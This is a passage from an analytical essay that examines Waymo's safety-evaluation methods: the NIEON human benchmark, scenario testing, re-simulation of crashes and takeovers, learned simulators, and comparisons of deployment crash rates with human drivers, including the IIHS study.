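Engström and colleagues fitted this line to 36 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, excluding drivers who were drowsy or looking away, and then compared it with average response times in four driving-simulator studies. The line explained 62% of the variation, which is encouraging, but there were only four data points. In the study where the danger developed most slowly, people took 3.16 seconds on average to respond, and the model predicted 2.36. An error in that direction makes the test harder for Waymo, because the model driver reacts sooner than real people did.

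Marking the two moments takes human judgement, and Engström and colleagues call one of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The later paper *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes ways to calculate surprise automatically, which developers could use during testing or in the car itself. A student thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, compared such measures with an older method based on the time gap between vehicles. Of the 1,225 highway events that at least one approach flagged as risky, both flagged 941. This overlap suggests that surprise is related to risk, but the comparison does not test the predicted reaction times.

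Once the model driver reacts, it brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, a limit taken from human crashes and near-crashes. The simulator runs braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing the results.

### Why an attentive driver

Waymo compares its system with a sober, attentive driver rather than an average driver or the people in the original crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that drivers in severe crashes are often drunk, drowsy or distracted, and that doing slightly better than them is not much of a goal. Kusano and colleagues argue that people can reasonably expect a driver to be sober and attentive.

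United Nations rules similarly require an automated system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, and they include models of such a driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, ask how competent and careful those models are. The same question applies to NIEON, because its name describes a driver's attention and sobriety, while the test depends on the reaction times and braking that engineers give the model.

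Another, more basic limitation is that NIEON takes over only once the conflict has begun. Until then, it follows the path and speed of the car being tested, so it can't slow down earlier, as a careful human might have on seeing children near the road.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead. Either driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and for simplicity the brakes reach full force at once. The braking itself takes about 16 metres.

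The danger takes about 0.8 seconds to become clear, so NIEON responds after 1.0 second. It travels 15 metres before braking and needs about 31 metres in all to stop. That is 4 metres more than it has, so it hits the pedestrian at about 7.5 metres per second (17 mph). The release responds after 0.4 seconds, needs about 22 metres and stops 5 metres before the pedestrian. Waymo would record one collision for NIEON and none for the release.

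If the release had approached at 20 metres per second, braking alone would have taken almost 29 metres, so both drivers would have hit the pedestrian however quickly they reacted. The collision count would be a tie even though the release had caused the problem by driving too fast, so another test has to catch that fault.

### Scoring a group

Waymo scores each group on collisions and on collisions likely to cause serious injury. The first measure excludes impacts that don't involve the front of the car and impacts while it is stationary. For the second, a model estimates the chance that someone suffers an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A crash between vehicles counts if that chance is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most pedestrians and for riders of bicycles and motorcycles, but 1.5% for child pedestrians, whom the front of a car can strike higher on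 the body.

The release has to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every safety group, as well as across all vehicle conflicts combined and all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. Good results with turning cars therefore cannot make up for bad results with cyclists.

Good and bad results can still cancel out within a group. Suppose NIEON has 30 collisions in a group of 200 scenarios and the release has 25. The release passes by this measure, even if ten of its collisions are in scenarios where NIEON avoided one. Kusano and colleagues say that beating NIEON in every variation is not practical, partly because NIEON's result always comes from the best of its three manoeuvres.

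The release for San Francisco and Phoenix met the criterion on both counts. Kusano and colleagues also describe a group of pedestrian scenarios where the score was misleading. The new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version, but reviewers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and took no further action, since the group still passed. Their decision seems sensible, but it shows that people have to interpret the scores, and they may be quicker to explain away a bad result than to question a good one.

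### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested its system on reconstructions of fatal crashes. In a 2021 study, which Scanlon and colleagues summarize in a later paper, researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 91, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed those crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers excluded vehicles that Waymo's minivan could not reasonably replace, such as heavy trucks, and roads where the system did not drive, which left 72 crashes.

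They then put Waymo's system in the place of one of the people involved and simulated the crash again. It replaced the initiator of the conflict in 52 simulations and the responder in 39. Some crashes appear twice because the system could take either role.

| Outcome with Waymo's system | As initiator | As responder |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided without an emergency manoeuvre | 52 | 20 |
| Avoided by emergency braking or steering | 0 | 12 |
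| Collision despite emergency action | 0 | 4 |
| Struck from behind | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 39 |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that stops at red lights will avoid a crash that a person caused by running one. Obeying the rules reliably would save lives, but these simulations could not reveal mistakes that only an automated system makes.

The responder results are more informative. The system avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%), most of them without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. But the sample favours any replacement driver, because it contains only conflicts in which people died. It leaves out the many conflicts that human drivers handled well, and the system might have failed in some of those.

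Scanlon and colleagues addressed part of this problem by having NIEON take over at the start of each conflict in the 16 responder cases where Waymo's system had needed emergency action. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's system and by 84% with NIEON.

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because Waymo's system had the lower risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. If each driver were equally likely to do better in each case, the chance of Waymo's system doing better in all six would be 1 in 64. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they mostly show an advantage in one type of conflict. Waymo's system did better mainly because it reacted faster. In three of the six,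 NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which may have given both drivers more room to swerve than they would have had on the road. Each crash had only one reconstruction, although the surviving evidence may have fitted several.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) formally published the comparison through SAE International in April 2026, with the same numbers as in 2022. The simulations did not test current software. They used the software that Waymo was running in Chandler in 2022, on a Chrysler minivan and on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

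### Who chooses the questions and the pass mark

An obvious objection to collision avoidance testing is that Waymo chooses the test scenarios itself. Its engineers draw on their knowledge of the system when they choose, so they could leave out conflicts it handles badly, perhaps without meaning to.

Waymo checks its list of test scenarios for gaps mainly by comparing it with outside crash data and its own road tests. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, reviewers examined 419 simulated collisions from supervised driving. In each case, the supervising specialist had taken over, and a crash occurred in simulation when the system kept driving. The list did not cover 106 of these collisions, or 25%. Many of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing conflicts.

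This is good evidence that the company looks for gaps and fixes them. It also means that a list engineers had built systematically from several sources was missing one in four of these conflicts. The list now covers all 419 by definition, so checking it against them again can't measure how complete it is. A new batch of conflicts would be a better test. The list would be approaching completeness if it lacked only 5% of them, but not if it lacked 25% again.

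Waymo uses these scenarios during development as well as for approval, and Scanlon and colleagues say it runs them daily. Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set because it allows a fair comparison between releases. But engineers who keep adjusting the software against the same scenarios may raise its test score more than they improve its driving. Waymo could guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret from its developers until the final evaluation.

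Another problem is that Waymo can change the pass mark by making NIEON faster or slower. It does this through the first number in the response-time formula, which is 0.63 seconds in the published version for rear-end conflicts. Waymo uses a faster driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but it has not published either setting. In the worked example, lowering 0.63 to 0.30 would cut NIEON's response time to 0.67 seconds, and NIEON would stop before hitting the pedestrian. A release that responded in 0.8 seconds would hit the pedestrian at a lower speed than the slower NIEON, so it would beat that version but lose to the faster one.

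Kusano and colleagues reply that Waymo bases the level on the minimum needed to avoid unreasonable risk and makes the targets stricter over time. They also argue that NIEON is a demanding standard because it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk in the Chandler crashes. That is a reasonable defence of the version used in the Chandler study, but Waymo may have used other settings to approve releases.

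### Conflicts outside the test

Even a complete list of scenarios with a strict pass mark would test only how a fully working car handles conflicts that somebody else starts. If a Waymo drives into a closed construction zone, no other road user has done anything surprising, so NIEON has nothing to respond to. The tests also leave out second collisions, such as another vehicle hitting the Waymo after it swerves around a cyclist, because Waymo would have to guess how the other drivers would behave.

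The scores also cannot predict a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Suppose that a release crashes in 5% of the scenarios in each of two groups, so that both groups have the same score. If cars meet the first kind of conflict once every 10,000 miles, the release will crash in one every 200,000 miles. If they meet the second kind once every 10 million miles, it will crash in one every 200 million miles.

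## Crash rates predicted from re-simulated driving

To predict a crash rate, Waymo has to know how often its cars will encounter each kind of conflict, and ordinary driving is the best source for that. So it takes miles its cars have already driven and works out how many crashes a release would have had on them with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calls this a simulated deployment and uses the result in the fifth approval criterion, predicted collision risk.

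### Replayed drives and supervised drives

Waymo predicts crash rates from re-simulated driving in two ways, one of which is to replay old drives. Engineers feed recordings of those drives into the new software, and a simulator calculates where the car would have gone. They can reuse every recorded mile for every release, and a single developer can run the test without booking a car. However, the simulated car soon departs from the recorded car's path, while other road users keep reacting to the recorded car.

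The other way is to let the new release drive a real car with a specialist at the wheel, and to simulate only the moments after the specialist takes over. This evidence is more credible because the software actually drove almost all of the miles and real people reacted to it, but it accumulates only as fast as the cars can drive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* concludes that neither simulation nor road driving is enough alone, because replay provides scale and supervised driving provides credibility. Waymo uses both to estimate crashes, unfinished trips and broken traffic rules.

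### What would have happened after a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains the calculation for supervised driving. The simulator starts with the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration when the human driver took over. It then runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data and checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user in the recording.

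An overlap does not necessarily mean a crash. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The specialist sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the Waymo keeps slowing, and the car behind, which moves as it did in the recording, drives into it.

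The outcome can depend on how that driver responds. In an invented example, both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 15 metres apart, when the Waymo starts slowing at 3 metres per second squared. If the car behind never brakes, it hits the Waymo after 3.2 seconds at a relative speed of 9.5 metres per second (21 mph). Waymo would therefore replace the recorded driver with a model of how a person would have responded. If the modelled driver starts braking after 1.2 seconds, at 5 metres per second squared, the cars stay at least about 10 metres apart, and Waymo records no contact.

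Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different events, such as a car braking ahead or somebody emerging from behind an obstacle. It calibrates them on human crashes and near-crashes. As in NIEON, the simulated person starts to respond when something contradicts what they expected. The models used for the published Phoenix results always produce the same response to the same situation, although Waymo also uses versions that allow for a range of responses.

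Sometimes an analyst's judgement replaces the model. One Phoenix takeover involved a car coming the wrong way at night. In simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That assumption is a guess, though it seems fair and counts against Waymo.

### From contact to injury

When a simulation ends in contact, Waymo estimates the harm based on what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle. It sorts the results into the four severity classes of ISO 26262, from no expected injury to possible critical injury. A crash falls in the minor-injury class when someone has at least a 10% chance of an injury rated 1 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Within that class, Schwall and colleagues separate crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. They expect an airbag to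 deploy in a simulated frontal impact when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 10 mph.

Suppose the driver in the invented example is reading a text message and never brakes. If the two cars weigh the same and move together after the impact, each changes speed by half of the 21 mph, just enough to deploy an airbag. If the Waymo weighs 2,200 kilograms and the other car 1,500, the lighter car's speed changes by almost 13 mph and the Waymo's by less than 9 mph. Small errors in the estimated speed or weight can move a crash from one category to another.

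### The Phoenix calculation

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a specialist on board in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without one by the end of September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Eight of the 47 (three actual and five simulated) were severe enough to set off an airbag, and none reached the two classes for severe injuries.

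Over about 6.2 million miles, these counts give 7.6 contacts per million miles, and 1.3 at the airbag level. Without the simulated events, the airbag-level rate would have been 0.5, missing more than half of the predicted crashes because the specialists intervened. The airbag-level rate is also imprecise because it is based on eight events. If such crashes happen at random, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles, even if every simulated outcome is correct.

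The absence of severe crashes in 6.1 million miles proves much less than it seems to. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about a 27% chance of covering that distance without one. The definitions of severe and serious-injury crashes don't match exactly, but the conclusion would hold even if they differed a fair amount. Schwall and colleagues say that this mileage can reveal moderate-to-large differences in minor events, but that estimating the frequency of severe ones requires other evidence, such as collision avoidance tests.

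The 7.6 figure also cannot be compared directly with a human crash rate from police records, because it includes events that few people would report, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. U.S. regulators estimated in 2010 that even among crashes that damaged property but injured nobody, 60% went unreported. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo's rates compared favourably with those in studies that continuously record ordinary drivers, but they add that valid comparisons of this kind are very hard to make, and they do not give the figures.

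According to Favarò and colleagues, reviewers compare the predicted rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, and also consider how confident they are in the difference from human drivers and how the release behaves in particular kinds of interaction. The comparison between releases is probably the most reliable of these. If Waymo's models make other drivers too alert, both the old release and the new one will look safer than they are, and much of the error will cancel out. It won't cancel if the new release brakes more abruptly and so relies more on the alertness of the driver behind it.

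### Errors in both directions

Replayed traffic can make a release look worse than it is. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) notes that recorded vehicles behave more aggressively than real ones because they cannot leave their original path to avoid anybody. Replayed traffic can also make a release look better than it is. For example, a cyclist who braked because the old software pulled out in front of her will brake at the same moment in the replay, whatever the new software does. She may therefore avoid a crash that she would not have seen coming in real traffic.

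The problem grows with the length of the simulation. In *SceneDiffuser++*, a paper from Waymo and the University of Texas at Austin, Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025) point out that a simulated car may turn into a street that is empty because the original car never entered it. This would make the predicted crash rate too low, because the empty street adds miles but no conflicts. Most simulators avoid the problem by replaying events of less than ten seconds, so they miss anything that takes longer to develop.

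Takeovers are the main difficulty in predicting crash rates from supervised driving. Treating every takeover as a near-disaster would greatly exaggerate the danger, since more than 99.9% of those in the Phoenix data led to no simulated contact. But takeovers can also hide danger, because the simulation covers only a few seconds and the specialist then drives a different course. A mistake the software would have made half a minute later is never counted.

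The 99.9% figure also depends on the modelled drivers. In the invented example, the driver behind avoids the Waymo if he responds within 2 seconds, so a simulation in which he always responds after 1.2 seconds will never produce a collision. If 2% of real drivers would have looked away for too long, 200 such situations should produce about four crashes, but Waymo would record none. Four more airbag-level crashes would have raised the Phoenix total from eight to twelve.

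Schwall and colleagues recognize both this error and its opposite, a simulated crash that a real person would have avoided. They suggest giving each event a probability of ending in a crash. A model with a range of reaction times can estimate that probability, and it seems clearly better than a single fixed response for approval decisions, provided the range includes people who are barely paying attention.

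Injury estimates are least certain for the most severe crashes. The worst event in the Phoenix data was a simulated crash with a car turning left across the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked and cut its speed by 12 mph, which left the crash just short of the severe-injury classes. If the simulator slightly overestimated that braking, the true number of severe crashes would be one instead of zero.

Like the collision avoidance tests, these estimates ignore any second impact. Schwall and colleagues defend this with police data from the area, in which 99% of collisions between vehicles had no later impact worse than the first. The figure was 95% for fatal collisions, so the omission matters more for the crashes that are most important to a safety case.

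### How Waymo checks the simulator

Waymo says it continually checks the credibility of its simulations. It compares real and simulated braking on a track and uses road driving to validate the simulator more generally.

Track tests provide good evidence about the car but little about the driver behind it, because Waymo cannot ask tired or distracted people to follow its test car. Waymo could learn more from near misses in which nobody took over from the software. Engineers could cut the recording just as the conflict begins, simulate the rest, and compare the result with what the people actually did. Neither of Waymo's 2020 papers reports how often its predictions pass such a test.

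How accurate a simulator must be depends on the decision it informs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests, 179 of which tried to reduce them. It concludes that reducing a difference does not by itself make the test results credible, and that researchers need to identify which differences can change a conclusion. In the invented example, an error of half a second in the following driver's response time doesn't change the outcome, but an error of a full second turns a safe stop into a crash.

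### Simulators that learn from driving

Waymo now builds simulators that learn how traffic behaves instead of replaying a recording. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the car.

SceneDiffuser++, a research version of this idea, is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible scene. It adds and removes cars and pedestrians as the trip goes on and controls the traffic lights, so the simulated car no longer ends up in an empty street. It was trained on 9.1-second clips but can simulate much longer trips. Tan and colleagues say that such a system could help estimate the safety of new software before release.

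*SceneDiffuser++* also identifies a problem in an earlier version, where one model generated the movements of both the Waymo and everyone else, which could lead to what the paper calls "collusion". Because the movements are calculated together, the other cars might make room for a manoeuvre that the Waymo has not begun, which real drivers would not do. SceneDiffuser++ aims to remove this problem, but other simulators may still have it. *Beyond Simulation* tested existing traffic models and found them biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle, whereas a safety test needs outside software to drive one of the cars.

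In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a more ambitious simulator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, send the car down a different route than the one it recorded, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

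These scenes could expose faults that no recorded drive would. They are harder to turn into a crash rate, because someone would have to estimate how often rare events, such as meeting an elephant, occur per million miles. Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road. Realistic pictures are weak evidence of a match. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) cites research showing that measures of image quality do not consistently track how perception software responds. Simulated fog may look right to an engineer and still be much easier for the car to handle than real fog.

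Waymo simulates too much driving for people to review, so it uses an AI system called the Critic to look for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. The Critic reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software risks evaluating its own performance.

### Whether the simulator is an independent witness

The Critic may not be independent of the driving software it evaluates. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers adapt it to each of the three jobs and then train smaller, faster models to imitate the adapted versions. The simulator and the Critic also help train the driving software through reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions and penalizes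 bad ones. Waymo then uses records from the fleet for the next round of improvements.

Sharing a foundation model makes engineering sense, because anything it learns about cyclists can improve all three systems. But the systems may also share its mistakes. Suppose the driving software mispredicts 100 kinds of rare manoeuvre by cyclists. A simulator built by other people from other data, and wrong about one rare manoeuvre in five, would miss about 20 of those faults. A simulator with the same errors as the driving software could miss nearly all of them, because its simulated cyclists would never make the manoeuvres that the software fails to predict.

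The fleet's records are also biased, because almost all of the recorded drives end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this kind of bias affects two models from outside Waymo, Vista and GEM. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and used each model to continue the scene from a point 0.5 to 2 seconds before impact. The models often generated a future without a collision. The researchers then trained their own model on a mixture of routine driving and thousands of crash clips, and report that it predicted collisions more faithfully while keeping false alarms relatively low.

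Reinforcement learning can make such optimism worse, because it rewards any behaviour that the simulator wrongly treats as safe. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained simulators on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contained no falls, then used them to train controllers for the robot. The single-network simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 trials. When the same controllers ran in a physics simulation, the robot fell in all 80 trials.

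Waymo has far more data than that, and its cars have been in real crashes. Its World Model also learned from a large and varied set of videos before Waymo adapted it to driving, so it draws on more than fleet data. Separate software in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The walking robots and the Vista and GEM results therefore show a type of error to watch for, but they aren't evidence that Waymo's simulator has it.

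Still, a simulator trained on the fleet's recordings provides at best partly independent evidence. Because the recordings come from real driving, Waymo's engineers can use the simulator to find mistakes in their assumptions about how people usually drive. But they cannot rely on it to reveal situations missing from the recordings or errors in the foundation model. The simulator is therefore more useful for finding faults and comparing releases than for showing that serious crashes will be very rare.

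As with the collision avoidance scenarios, Waymo could keep some records out of the data used to train the driving software, the simulator and the Critic. Schwall and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2020 by simulating each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time. Engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so a newer release would have scored misleadingly well. Keeping test records separate is harder when the fleet's records continually feed all three systems.

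The choice of records would also matter. The robot simulators had been accurate on recordings that the researchers kept out of training, but those recordings, like the training data, contained no falls. For Waymo, the most informative test set would consist of crashes and near misses, preferably including some from other companies' cars and from human drivers.

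## Crash rates after deployment

Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both groups. The hard part is making sure that the two crash counts cover the same kind of event and the two mileage figures cover the same kind of driving.

### The reporting order

The fleet's crash count comes from reports filed under the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. regulator of vehicle safety. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At first it covered any physical contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found reports of cars running over small debris and of a parking gate arm coming down on a car. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage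 to roughly the level at which people must call the police. Waymo (2025) used files from both versions of the order for that month's data.

The change makes counts of minor collisions hard to compare over time. It matters less for Waymo's main figures, which cover injuries and airbag deployments, because companies still have to report those. Many of the other reported collisions are very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

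NHTSA wanted the incident reports mainly to find defects, so *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats them as surveillance and regards studies that also count miles as stronger evidence for comparisons. A growing fleet will file more reports every year even if its driving improves.

Before calculating its crash rates, Waymo removes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a valid space. Police records leave out such vehicles too, so the rule keeps the two data sets consistent. But if a Waymo brakes abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist without touching the Waymo, the crash does not count.

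### Miles and the human benchmark

No federal rule requires companies to publish how far their driverless cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing, so almost every study of driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles, and only surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would appear to crash twice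 as often against a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### Crashes that people do not report

Waymo has to report every alleged injury, while human drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to police, so Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's safety page gives two different estimates of the unreported share, 60% and almost 70%. This inconsistency is a good reason not to base a comparison on those crashes.

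The 32% underreporting figure is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco may report more or fewer of their crashes than drivers in Phoenix. Removing the correction lowers the human rate from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, which still leaves Waymo with a 74% advantage, down from 82%. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. If people fail to report some of those as well, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

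### The same streets at the same hours

Crash rates also vary within a county. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo researchers, adjust for this by weighting the human rate according to where Waymo's cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i* × human crash rate in area *i*)

In a hypothetical county, people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 20% of their miles in the centre, so the county average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, the rate for people driving the same mix of areas. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly above the county average but 38% below the benchmark.

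The adjustment is fair in principle, but it makes the result depend on estimates of human mileage in small areas. Waymo publishes the crashes and miles for each map cell, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

Public mileage figures are annual averages, so the human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page cannot be matched to the hours when its cars drive. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks for each hour and weekday. Using benchmarks matched by place, day and hour, Waymo (2026) reports 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 127 million miles, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That is about 2.8 fewer per million miles, compared with 3.1 in the latest figures, which are not matched by hour. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them may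 not be due to night driving alone, but most of Waymo's advantage remains after matching by hour.

*RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, is now a shared guide to many of these choices. It gives fifteen recommendations for retrospective studies of automated vehicles, such as matching crash definitions, places and road types. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter, although both add 250,000 miles. The checklist's authors include staff of Waymo, Waymo's former competitor Cruise, the insurer Swiss Re and several universities, as well as two of the three people who wrote *Rise of the machines*. A study that follows the checklist has therefore dealt with the known problems by standards that Waymo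 helped to write.

### What the latest figures add up to

Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82.12%. By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes (841 ÷ 0.8212) and Waymo had about 183, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

This table breaks the same totals down by city. The expected crashes are the human rate multiplied by Waymo's miles, and the last two columns are calculated from the percentage reductions that Waymo publishes.

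| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes (approx.) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 87% |
| Total | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

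San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because its human benchmark crash rate is so high. The overall percentage can therefore change when Waymo moves cars between cities, even if the software stays the same. The percentage also depends heavily on whether the San Francisco benchmark is accurate.

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a difference of 55, which implies about 58 expected and 3 observed. Given random variation, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human benchmark. Missing police reports are a more practical source of uncertainty, because Waymo uses them to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes among the unknown cases would reduce the advantage from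 95% to 90%.

Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet that drove no better than people would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

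Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The claim fits the figures for serious injuries, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, but not those for injuries of any kind, where the human rate is less than 6 times Waymo's. Axios also warns that companies report their data so differently that the public has no common standard for judging such claims.

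Earlier Waymo papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used similar methods and found large reductions in crash rates over 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles.

### The insurers' institute reads the reports

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that U.S. car insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues read the written descriptions of the automated vehicles' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to costly sensors and the company's name on the car. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

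Researchers began with 1,692 crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents from all companies. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to assess. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

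A count of 64 crashes is subject to chance. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% Poisson interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest true average that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 64 crashes, the interval is 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Waymo's crash rate would be 76% below the human rate at the low end and 60% below it at the high end.

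Almost all of the uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes from Waymo's smaller crash count, and the interval already includes it. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that it is hard to compare so few crashes with the more than 24 million that people had across the country, but the size of the human record hardly matters here. Waymo makes the same point about an older set of 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles, saying the difference from human drivers would have been statistically significant even if people had driven only 10 million miles.

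The objection has more force for individual cities. The intervals below come from the same Poisson calculation.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
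| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo had two crashes in Austin, too few to tell with any confidence whether it did better or worse than human drivers there. In San Francisco, the upper end of the interval for Waymo's crash rate is only just below the human rate.

Much of the driving behind the overall human rate of 4.06 was in Los Angeles, while most of Waymo's was in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 3.84, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that, so the mix of cities barely affects the result.

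### How much depends on judgement

The decision about which crashes a person would report has a much larger effect. Before that step, the federal data contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymos, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate from police statistics. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 crashes they were confident about, and not the 39 they marked "maybe", the rate would have been 0.5 per million miles, 88% below the human rate.

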